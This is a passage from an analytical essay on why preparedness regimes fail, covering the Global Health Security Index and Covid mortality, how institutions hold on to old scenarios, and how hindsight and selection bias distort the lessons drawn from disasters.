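Another team reached a similar view of the early findings after studying 85 countries. It measured how deadly Covid was in the first wave by comparing the rate at which patients died with the rate at which they recovered. Higher scores in each index category it tested were associated with a deadlier epidemic when that category was considered alone. When the team considered many factors together, the age of the population and how early the virus had arrived mattered far more. Only higher detection scores were still associated with a deadlier epidemic, and the association was small. High-scoring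 countries also had fewer excess deaths that officials had not attributed to Covid, which suggests that low-scoring countries missed more of their Covid deaths. The researchers concluded that the reversed correlation was largely an artefact. Their analysis removes a reason to think that preparation did harm, but does not show that it saved lives.

Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, found a similar reversal among American states with two other preparedness indices. Higher scores were associated with more recorded deaths early in 2020. In the next period, a higher score on one of the indices was associated with fewer excess deaths.

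Islands caused a separate problem. In the made-up example, A's ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1 and B's is 2, so the higher score goes with fewer deaths relative to expectation. Suppose a third country is an island that scores 30, closes its borders and has a fifth of the deaths expected for its age structure. Adding it makes the correlation between score and death ratio slightly positive, at about 0.13.

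In 2024, researchers analysed 49 islands separately from 145 other jurisdictions so that the islands would not distort the results. In the non-island jurisdictions, index scores and age-standardised excess deaths had a correlation of −0.53, and a score five points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people after adjusting for income. The researchers found no clear link among the islands, which had slightly lower average scores (35.0 compared with 38.9) but far fewer excess deaths (about 59 per 100,000 compared with 155). They suggested adding border control to the index, including the ability to keep a virus out altogether.

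The analysis explains why islands obscured the pattern, but its death estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates. It therefore cannot show whether the link depends on IHME's model.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not have to model missing deaths. They projected each country's expected deaths from its 2015–2019 records and calculated the excess as a share of that projection. Dividing by expected deaths partly corrects for age, because expected deaths are higher in older populations.

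Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When Jang and colleagues separated the advanced economies from the emerging ones, the link was no longer significant in most years. The advanced economies scored about 10 points higher on average and had lower excess mortality, so the difference between the two groups accounted for most of the overall link. They concluded that the index mainly reflects a country's broader wealth and institutions.

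That is plausible, but their sample provides little evidence about poor countries, which seldom have complete records. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest link harder to detect. Ledesma and colleagues used three times as many countries and still found a link after allowing for income, though only with IHME's figures.

Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, which includes some capacity that countries built after the virus arrived. The UK's score for capacity in hospitals, clinics and care centres rose from 48.9 in 2019 to 65.1 in 2021 (GHS Index, *United Kingdom*). A link between the 2021 scores and pandemic outcomes is therefore not strictly a prediction. This probably matters little for the overall pattern, because Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results with the 2019 edition.

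### Whether the index should have predicted deaths

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argued that critics had used the wrong test. They first raised problems with the data and method:

- Countries with strong health systems count deaths more completely, which can reverse the correlation.
- A single total of deaths cannot represent how well a country did, since some did well early and badly later, and governments also tried to limit economic and social harm.
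- Comparing countries at one moment is a poor way to judge policies that changed as new variants and vaccines arrived.

They argued mainly that the scores were meant to show gaps that a country could fill, and that other governments cannot hold it to account for bad leadership or low trust. A hospital's record on infection control should predict how many of its surgical patients die, because the causes of those deaths are fairly stable and well known. In a pandemic, the value of a laboratory or a trained epidemiologist depends on political leaders and on whether people follow advice. These capacities are "necessary but not sufficient" for a good response.

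Rose and colleagues made a similar argument about fire safety. Fire alarms are worth having, but an inspector who checks that they work and that a building's managers have practised an evacuation still cannot know whether people will leave when the alarm sounds.

This is a good defence of the index as a list of gaps. New Zealand may even have used it that way. Rose and colleagues cite press reports that its government designed its strategy to avoid straining the weak points the index had found. But the claim that the capacities are necessary needs evidence too, and Think Global Health wrote that Vietnam's early success suggested a high rank was not necessary. Both views can be true if a few capacities, such as laboratory testing, are necessary but a high total score is not. In that case, ranking countries by total score will mislead.

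The argument also fits the ranking less well than the checklist. Readers will expect the countries at the top of a readiness ranking to cope better. If leadership and trust determine whether the other capacities work, a score that gives those two factors little weight cannot support that expectation, even if it helps a health ministry find gaps.

Stoto and colleagues relied on Ledesma's finding that risk environment had the strongest link with deaths, and described it as controlling for the other categories. But Ledesma and colleagues tested each category in a separate regression. Countries with effective governments also tend to score well in the other categories, so the data do not show how much each category contributes on its own.

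### What "misranked" can fairly mean

When deaths are corrected for age and missing records, analyses find anything from no link between a country's score and its deaths to a moderate link, with higher scores going with fewer deaths. Much of that variation comes from the choice of death estimates. These better data don't support the claim that countries the index ranked as better prepared did worse.

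The top of the 2019 ranking was partly misleading. The United States came first in the index but only 41st among 57 high-income countries on the ratio that Ledesma and colleagues used, counting from the fewest deaths. The index ranked it 30th of the 57 for risk environment, a warning that its overall score obscured. Australia, fourth in the index, did have one of the four lowest ratios.

The 2019 Index may have ranked countries' capacities roughly correctly. Nobody has shown that the US lacked the laboratories and trained staff for which it got credit. If a government had a capacity and did not use it, the government failed at execution. But the Index was wrong to publish a ranking that readers would take as a forecast while assuming that governments would use what they had. The low scores for islands involved a second mistake, because the Index counted the risks of isolation but gave no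 credit for the ability to close a border.

The UK's high rank is also weak evidence that the country was ready for a coronavirus, since its officials had let influenza stand for all pandemics. South Korea, which ranked ninth, had reformed its system after a MERS outbreak in 2015, and Rose and colleagues counted it among the few countries without excess deaths.

According to its website, the 2021 GHS Index had 171 questions, including new ones on misinformation and on expanding testing for unknown diseases. All six categories counted equally, which raised the weight of the risk environment category from 12.8% to 16.7%. The United States again ranked first, with a score of 75.9.

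In July 2026 a coalition of African and international organisations published a successor index covering Africa's 54 countries. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa Health Security Index* (2026) reports that 52 of them had raised their scores by at least a point. The average score rose in every category except risk environment, which had tracked Covid deaths most closely.

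## How institutions keep an old scenario in place

In each of these regimes, someone doubted the assumed scenario before it failed. General Michel doubted France's scenario, FAA analysts wrote about suicide hijackings, and a Japanese government body forecast large earthquakes where TEPCO assumed none. Hallett records that British scientists had called coronaviruses a "clear and present danger". These doubts changed little, and institutions as different as armies and banks set them aside in much the same ways.

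The sociologist Barry Turner gave an early general account in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), starting from public inquiries into three major disasters. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out the sequence he found. At first people share beliefs about hazards and follow rules that fit them. During an "incubation period" that often lasts years, events that contradict these beliefs pile up, but nobody notices or understands them. Then a triggering event exposes the gap between the beliefs and the actual hazards.

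Turner also explained how competent organisations make very large mistakes. An error made near the centre passes down the hierarchy, and each department faithfully carries out its part. He called the result a "large-scale, but orderly error", which describes a false scenario assumption well.

### Specialists and tests

Once officials adopt a scenario, they recruit specialists in it, buy equipment for it and train people to meet it, then ask those specialists for advice at the next review. Before 2008 the UK had separate expert groups on new and emerging infections and on pandemic influenza. It replaced both with a single committee on pandemic influenza, and replaced that with a group on new respiratory viruses only in 2014. Hallett found that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and that groupthink often undermined their advice, though the committee's name does not prove that its members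 ignored other diseases.

French officers before 1914 had a similar stake, if Snyder is right that they favoured attack because it justified long military service. But people do not always defend a scenario they profit from. Goldman Sachs's traders earned money from mortgages and still agreed to cut the bank's exposure to them.

Officials usually base the tests on the scenario too, so a good result seems to confirm it. American banks passed stress tests in which interest rates fell, and governments scored well on an index that assumed they would use the capacities they had. A test can also challenge the scenario, as Prételat's did in 1938, but his superiors did not act on the result.

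### Quiet years and known flaws

Years without a disaster can persuade people that their defences work. For two decades before 2001, US government auditors reported serious weaknesses in airport screening, according to the 9/11 Commission. The years without a disaster had more influence than these warnings, and one official testified that the agency thought it had won the battle against hijacking.

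A decade without a hijacking can be weak evidence that the defences work. Suppose that someone seriously attempts a hijacking once in 20 years on average, and that an official thinks the defences are equally likely to stop every attempt or none. If the defences work, a decade without a hijacking is certain. If they don't, there is still about a 60% chance of one (0.95¹⁰). After such a decade, the official's confidence in the defences should rise from 50% to only about 63%.

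The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a more troubling case, in which people had evidence of a flaw and got used to it. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan expected to find that NASA managers had broken the rules, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that they had consistently followed a clear procedure.

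The flaw was in the O-rings, rubber seals that were meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers could learn how the seals had performed only after a shuttle came back. They repaired what had gone wrong and added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttles kept returning, NASA came to accept the risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

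Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Each safe return made the flaw look more ordinary, so the next sign of trouble seemed less alarming. PSNet (2005), a patient-safety website, summarises two other causes she found: units kept what they knew to themselves, and people explained away unwanted test results. She argued, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, that the search for rule-breakers had distracted attention from what engineers and managers had come to accept together. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigation board, on which Vaughan sat, reached similar findings.

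Among the regimes here, Silicon Valley Bank comes closest to fitting Vaughan's account, because it failed its own liquidity tests and carried on. The French army does not fit at all, because it had lost a war in 1870 and fear of losing another kept its staff writing new plans.

### The cost of admitting a worse scenario

Planning for a worse scenario usually obliges someone to spend money, hold more capital or close a plant. Often the people who would bear these costs also assess the risk, and they can avoid the costs by assuming a milder scenario or asking for more study. TEPCO feared that new safety measures would alarm the public, and bankers had little reason to simulate severe shocks in which they expected to lose their bonuses. Cost does not always prevent action, as the voluntary work on the wall at Tokai Daini shows.

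Some plans are also written mainly to reassure outsiders. Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), calls them "fantasy documents". His examples include the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, a promise to collect 10 million gallons of oil from the sea, and a promise to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident. Planners make such plans seem plausible by treating a rare disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Electricity companies, for example, regularly restore power after storms, and they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for natural disasters. British officials did something similar when they used influenza as the model for all pandemics.

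Clarke's theory explains why a plan can survive for years without anyone checking whether it would work, since its readers only want to know that it exists. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, found it unclear whether such plans merely do nothing or make disasters worse by lowering people's guard, but he suspected that they do harm. A small piece of evidence for this comes from Wales, where the government's risk register described emergencies in very broad terms. The government's most senior official told the Covid-19 inquiry that this "probably gave some inappropriate assurance" to the government itself.

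### Leaving out unlikely events

Many planners discard events below some level of likelihood before anyone estimates the damage. Suppose one event has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 500,000. A planner who drops everything below a 1% chance keeps the first event, with 100 expected deaths, and discards the second, with 500.

Value at risk (VaR) leaves out rare losses by design, and the UK's reasonable worst-case scenario must meet a minimum likelihood. A bank stress test can include rare events because the supervisor can choose a scenario without first agreeing how probable it is.

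In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) writes that nuclear regulators began judging accidents by their likelihood partly for political reasons. Drawing on earlier scholars, he says that American officials in the 1960s had mostly studied how bad an accident could be, and their findings threatened support for nuclear power. They began to separate "credible" accidents from "hypothetical" ones, which needed no preparation. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the preferred contractor for the main study, refused to estimate the probabilities from so little data, and the regulator replaced it. In 1978 a review group sponsored by the regulator found that people were misusing the results to judge whether reactors were acceptable, but the method stayed in use.

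Before 2011, the rate of severe accidents was often put at one per 100,000 years for each reactor. If 400 reactors had each run for 40 years, a generous estimate of the world's total by then, the expected number of severe accidents would be 0.16, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 1,650. Three had happened, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. Downer grants that the calculations could have been right and the world unlucky, but the odds make this hard to believe.

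### Copied assessments

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are responsible for much of their own emergency planning, so four governments appeared to agree that influenza was the main danger. Hallett found that three of them had copied the UK's method. Scotland put its own population figures into the UK assessment, and Wales had no national assessment. Northern Ireland prepared assessments in 2009 and 2013 but did not update the second before the pandemic. Mark Drakeford, then first minister of Wales, defended relying on the UK government's expertise and capacity. That reliance is reasonable for a small government, but it means the government's agreement is not further evidence that influenza was the main danger.

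TEPCO made the same mistake when it pointed out that every utility used the JSCE method. In the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise, by contrast, each bank wrote its own scenario, and the scenarios varied widely.

### Warnings that have to be specific

Institutions that receive many warnings often choose among them by asking for detail about who, where and when. Warnings about a new kind of event tend to be vague because there are no earlier cases, so institutions discard them first. The existing plan does not have to meet the same standard. For example, the FAA's plan assumed that hijackers would want to negotiate, but nobody there had specific evidence that the next ones would.

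In July 2001 the FAA warned airlines that active terrorist groups were known to train for hijackings. It said it had no credible evidence of specific plans against US aviation and asked airlines to be prudent. It ordered no major new measures against hijacking that summer. The system had also long been at an intermediate alert level meant for times when an attack was likely, so airlines no longer learned much from the level.

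More detail would not always have helped. Joffre kept his plan in 1914 although his intelligence service had the Germans' own documents.

### The mechanisms across the six regimes

In this table, "yes" means the historical record shows the mechanism at work, and "partly" means it shows some of the steps or the evidence is mixed. The pandemic column combines the UK's risk assessments with the Global Health Security Index.

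| Mechanism | French war plans | Aviation security | Bank risk models | Bank stress tests | Fukushima Daiichi | Pandemic plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists defend the scenario they work on | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Officials write tests from the scenario | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| People take quiet years as proof | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
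| A worse scenario would be costly to admit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Planners drop unlikely events early | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Others copy the assessment | yes | partly | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Warnings must be specific | no | yes | partly | yes | yes | no |

Cost appears in every column, but it explains little, because places that prepared well also had to pay for it. The common complaint that bureaucrats defend their own specialty has the least support. Several entries could reasonably be one step higher or lower, and all six regimes were chosen because they failed, which limits what we can conclude from the pattern.

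### Explaining the failure away

A disaster ought to discredit the assessment that ruled it out. Downer asks why nuclear risk assessment kept its authority after Fukushima, and he finds four defences:

- The assessment did not fail, because the wave was larger than the design basis and nobody had claimed the plant would survive it. Downer replies that choosing the design basis is part of the assessment.
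- The failure does not matter elsewhere, because the plant was old and Japanese. But an American company designed the reactors, and 23 reactors of that type were running in the United States.
- The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules. Downer answers that people always break some rules, and that at claimed odds of one in 100,000 years even rare lapses matter.
- Experts have found the error and corrected it. He accepts that assessments improve, but nobody can know how many errors remain.

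His answer on rule-breaking makes it harder to separate false assumptions from bad execution. If a plan works only when everyone follows every rule, its scenario includes perfect compliance, which is probably a false assumption. The FAA's no-fly list, nominally a failure of execution, also had this weakness because it relied on other agencies to supply the names.

Downer also warns against treating such defences simply as deception, since the evidence is often truly ambiguous. Turner had noticed a more innocent version, in which an inquiry after a disaster turns a messy problem into a tidy one that an institution knows how to solve. The reinforced cockpit door was a solution of this kind, and it failed when the threat came from inside the cockpit.

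### What a fixed scenario is good for

Institutions have good reasons to keep a scenario for a long time. Flight crews and emergency workers become skilled by repeating the same drill. Supervisors can compare a bank with its rivals, or with itself a year earlier, only if the test stays roughly the same. A stable rule also makes clear what an institution must do, so a regulator or court can hold it to account.

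Turner himself thought that organisations coordinate by getting their decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". An institution that reopened every assumption each month could not train anyone. Guillén notes that Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. Downer concedes that regulators should not abandon a method at the first contrary result, since a measurement showing that water boils at 98°C probably comes from a bad thermometer.

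Hallett also warns that people who hear too many false alarms stop believing the true ones. Requiring warnings to be specific is a crude way to avoid this, but the FAA had so many open threat files that it needed some rule.

These arguments support keeping the drill and the standard stable. They are much weaker reasons not to test the scenario separately, since a few people can do that while everyone else keeps training.

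### Evidence for the remedies

Like most inquiries, Hallett's recommends external red teams, an independent advisory body, a review of strategy at least every three years, and a wider range of scenarios. The case for these remedies rests mostly on what went wrong without them, and the evidence from places that had something similar is mixed.

Prételat's exercise and the German war games of 1939–40 show that a red team can come close to predicting what happens. The German command adopted a plan that used the results, while the French command did not change its deployment. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since Manstein had already been pressing for the German plan, but they suggest that a red team helps only if someone with authority has to respond to its findings.

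Outside reviewers can assume the same scenario as insiders. The Gore Commission was independent of the FAA but still focused overwhelmingly on explosives. A reviewer who disagrees may also lose the work, as Brookhaven did. An outside scenario can still prompt action, as when one from the local prefecture led Tokai Daini's owner to build its wall. But TEPCO responded to a forecast from the national government by waiting for another study.

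Fixed review dates would have helped in Northern Ireland, where nobody looked again, but they do less when reviewers reuse the old method. UK assessments ranked influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before the pandemic, through several revisions. TEPCO's 2009 update used the 2002 method and barely raised its estimate. Downer notes that regulators had periodically reassessed the type of reactor used at Fukushima Daiichi by newer criteria and had declared it safe each time.

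Using several scenarios helps only if they differ more from one another than the Federal Reserve's did in 2014. The European Central Bank got more variety by letting banks choose their own scenarios, but it is too early to say whether those banks will lose less in a crisis.

Better evidence will be slow to arrive. Suppose red teams halve the chance that a preparedness regime fails in a disaster, from 60% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large effect, a study would need about 42 disasters among institutions with red teams and 42 among those without. If 100 institutions each face their disaster once in 50 years, it would take 42 years to observe those 84 disasters.

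Researchers could instead count how often a red team's findings change a budget or a rule, since they can observe those changes within months. But an institution can change a rule for show. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist to prove that someone has done something, and that it is hard to test whether anyone learned.

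## What hindsight and the choice of cases do to the lessons

Knowing that these six regimes failed makes each failure look easier to foresee than it was (hindsight bias). Choosing them because they failed also leaves out institutions that planned in the same way and came to no harm (selection on the outcome).

### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred, a different one for each group, so three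 of the four read a false ending. These groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

Among English-speaking students, those who read an account without its ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff also tested accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and had the most effect when the outcome had seemed unlikely.

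Reading an ending also changed which facts the students thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who were given no ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory rated it at 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. An investigator reading old memos after a disaster is in much the same position as the students who had read an ending.

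Fischhoff then gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had not read an ending. In a third experiment, which is closest to what an inquiry does, students guessed how others who had not read an ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months later, people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened.

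### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not. An earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, and called the effect small. Both found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, so the averages may overstate the bias of someone reading about a real event.

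FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60, and the other two failed. The effect also depends on the question people are asked. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after they had happened, yet remembered their own expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. Someone can therefore sincerely call an outcome unforeseeable and still misremember their own forecast.

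It is unclear whether people can correct for hindsight bias if they try. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people has no noticeable effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce the bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more hopeful result. Its participants first gave the actual outcome a 59% chance, but lowered this to 49% when they had to judge it from a foresight perspective.

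Nobody has measured hindsight bias in the inquiries that produced most of the evidence on the six regimes, but there is evidence of it in other written accounts. *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2017) compared Wikipedia articles from before and after many kinds of event. Most showed no hindsight bias, but those about disasters did. Readers of the biased articles then became more biased, including those who already knew about the event.

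### Judging a decision by its result

A reader who knows the exact odds behind a decision can still judge it unfairly because of how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about medical decisions and gave them the odds that the doctor or patient had known. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, on a scale from −3 to 3. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count said they should not.

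Twenty students is a small sample, and some remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect of the ending was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and it was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count.

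Outcome bias also makes successful decisions look better than they were. Goldman Sachs's decision to cut its mortgage exposure in December 2006 now looks wise, but it would probably look timid if house prices had kept rising. Baron and Hershey also point out that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when we know nothing about what the decision-maker knew. On the day of the tsunami, an outsider could reasonably suspect that TEPCO had planned badly, but once the company's calculations were public, the height of the wave added little to the case against it.

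### Warnings found by searching backwards

Inquiries start with the disaster and look for what led to it. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the wrong turns someone starting at the entrance might take.

Suppose an agency receives 200 equally credible warnings in a year, and three of them concern an attack that then takes place. An inquiry that searches the files for anything connected with the attack will find those three and have no reason to open the other 197. It will report that officials ignored three good warnings. But to an official reading the files before the attack, each warning had only a 1.5% chance of being right. Responding to all 200 would have been worthwhile only if the harm from the attack was at least 200 times the cost of one response.

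Roberta Wohlstetter made this argument about the Japanese attack of December 1941 in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers had read a message from Tokyo asking its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in each part of the harbour. Read alone, the message looks like an announcement of the attack, but Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships at other ports, including Panama and San Diego. Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage Fischhoff quotes, that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Fischhoff recalled in *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced his research because it described how people had blamed the fleet's commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

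Some historians think Roberta Wohlstetter overstated how much irrelevant information, or "noise", hid the warnings of Pearl Harbor. David Kahn argued in 1991 that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack there, so the Americans had too little information. Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when codebreakers did learn the target and the navy acted on it. The comparison suggests that better intelligence can prevent a surprise, although by then the navy was at war and readier to believe a warning.

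Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. The facts usually support more than one interpretation, and the usual remedies have drawbacks. Planning for the worst case is expensive, repeated false alarms make people slower to respond, and officials soon learn to ignore a colleague whose job is to disagree. Betts thought reforms would help only a little, and that governments should expect some surprises to succeed.

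His general claim cannot excuse a particular failure, since any failure is consistent with it, but it does change what one should ask of a planner. Wohlstetter thought that because certainty is impossible, "our plans must work without it". A planner who did not predict an event may have done nothing wrong, but one whose plan fails whenever the prediction is wrong has made a mistake that others could have pointed out beforehand.

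### Failures without the survivors

Even a fair history of each disaster would leave out the preparedness regimes that did not fail. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, explained why such omissions matter in political science. Studies of a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan and South Korea, had linked growth to repressing labour unions, but the link almost vanished in a larger set of developing countries. Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion.

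The same problem applies to preparedness. Suppose that ten of 100 regimes fail, and that nine of those ten had a narrow scenario. To judge whether narrow scenarios are dangerous, we need to know how many of the other 90 had one too.

| | If 27 survivors were narrow | If 81 survivors were narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Failed regimes with a narrow scenario | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All regimes with a narrow scenario | 36 | 90 |
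| All regimes with a broad scenario | 64 | 10 |
| Failure rate with a narrow scenario | 25% | 10% |
| Failure rate with a broad scenario | 1.6% | 10% |

A narrow scenario makes failure about 16 times as likely in the left-hand column and makes no difference in the right-hand column. Someone who studied only the ten failures would see nine narrow scenarios in either column.

Nobody has counted the plans that assumed a narrow scenario and did not fail, but narrow scenarios seem to be common. British officials write one reasonable worst case for each risk, Japanese utilities all used the JSCE method, and every European power adopted an offensive doctrine before 1914. The right-hand column may therefore be closer to the truth than a list of disasters suggests. The same caution applies to the mechanisms that keep old scenarios in place, such as cost and copied assessments, because they presumably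 also affect institutions that never fail.

Adding survivors does not solve the problem if the researcher decides which regimes count as narrow after learning which ones failed. Suppose half of all regimes are narrow and narrowness has no effect on failure, so five of the ten failures and 45 of the 90 survivors are narrow. A researcher who knows which regimes failed finds something missing from four of the five broad failures and calls them narrow too. Hindsight alone then produces a failure rate of 17% (9 in 54) for narrow regimes and 2% (1 in 46) for broad ones.

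A single failed case can still refute the claim that a plant is safe if it meets its licence. Failed cases can also show, step by step, how a failure happened, but not how often the same steps end harmlessly. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that debates about this bias sometimes get stuck because researchers disagree about which outcome they are explaining. With Fukushima Daiichi, for instance, the outcome could be the flooding of the site or the melting of the cores, and each requires different comparisons.

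### Cases that failure lists omit

Lists of preparedness failures seldom include disasters that planners expected but that never came. In early 1976 a new influenza virus, apparently related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Vaccine had arrived too late for most people in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, so American health officials wanted to act early this time. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

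Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base. In December officials suspended the campaign after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job.

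Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the vaccination campaign in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written for the next health secretary. They reported that most of the expert advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. If the chance was 10%, a sensible decision to prepare would look like a waste nine times out of ten. Their better criticism, which did not depend on whether a pandemic came, was that officials had decided to make the vaccine and to use it in a single step, when they could have made it, stored it and waited for more cases.

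Other regimes have never faced the event they were built for. Since the 1960s Switzerland has built enough nuclear shelter places for its whole population, and nobody knows how well they would work. Untested regimes can distort the failure rates too. In the left-hand column of the table, suppose that 18 of the 36 narrow regimes had faced a disaster, but only two of the 64 broad ones. Nine of the 18 and one of the two failed, so both kinds failed half the time they were tested. The narrow regimes would have had a higher overall failure rate only because they were in more dangerous places.

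Successful preparation is hard to study because it leaves little evidence. Before 2000, American companies and government agencies spent about $100 billion correcting software that stored years as two digits, and few systems failed on 1 January. Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth, noting that countries with much lower spending, such as Italy, also had few failures. That comparison supports their view better than the low number of American failures does, though those countries also benefited from corrections that others had made to shared software.

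### Checks that help

Comparing similar places that made different assumptions avoids some of these problems, since the places that did well are in the sample from the start. The comparison should include every place in the hazard's path, not just one admired survivor. Onagawa, for example, had a tsunami estimate as low as Fukushima Daiichi's in the 1960s. Its builders chose much higher ground, but it still survived only narrowly.

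Documents written before the event prove that someone had a doubt at the time, but not that the doubt stood out. Investigators can test whether it did by reading all documents of the same kind from the same period, such as every threat file an agency opened in one month, and asking people who do not know the outcome to rank them. I have found no sign that any inquiry into the six regimes did so.

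Forecasts help most when people write them down with a number and a date, because Fischhoff and Beyth's subjects did not reliably remember theirs. Lehman's analysts gave a housing meltdown a 5% chance, and a single crash cannot prove that figure wrong. But if ten of 20 events given a 5% chance happened, the forecaster would clearly be underestimating risk. Writing a prediction down may not change how expected the result seems to its author afterwards. *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, by Rubin, describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers presenting conference posters, in which those who had registered their plans in advance found their results neither more nor less expected than the others did. A dated forecast is still useful because other people can check it.

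Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how likely events such as a failed pump or a lost power line were to lead to reactor core damage. If 20 such events happen in a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents that year is 0.02, or one every 50 years at that rate. The estimates depend on the same risk models that regulators use elsewhere, so they can miss the same things.

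A near miss can also reveal a danger missing from the models. In December 1999 a storm pushed water over the dykes at the Blayais nuclear plant in France, flooding rooms and disabling some safety equipment, but the reactors stayed safe. Operators anywhere could have learned that a flood can disable several back-up systems at once. But people often treat a near miss as proof that the defences work, as NASA did with its O-rings.

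### What survives in the six cases

The evidence for these checks varies from case to case.

| Regime | Similar case with a different result | Doubt written down before the event | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| French war plans | Weak | Michel, Prételat, Georges | None |
| Aviation security | United 93, in part | FAA analysts | Air France 8969 |
| Bank risk models | Banks with small losses | Daníelsson and colleagues | Long-Term Capital Management |
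| Bank stress tests | Banks that survived 2023 | SVB's own liquidity tests | None |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa, Tokai Daini | TEPCO's 2008 calculation | Blayais |
| Pandemic plans | Nearly every country | British scientists on coronaviruses | SARS, MERS |

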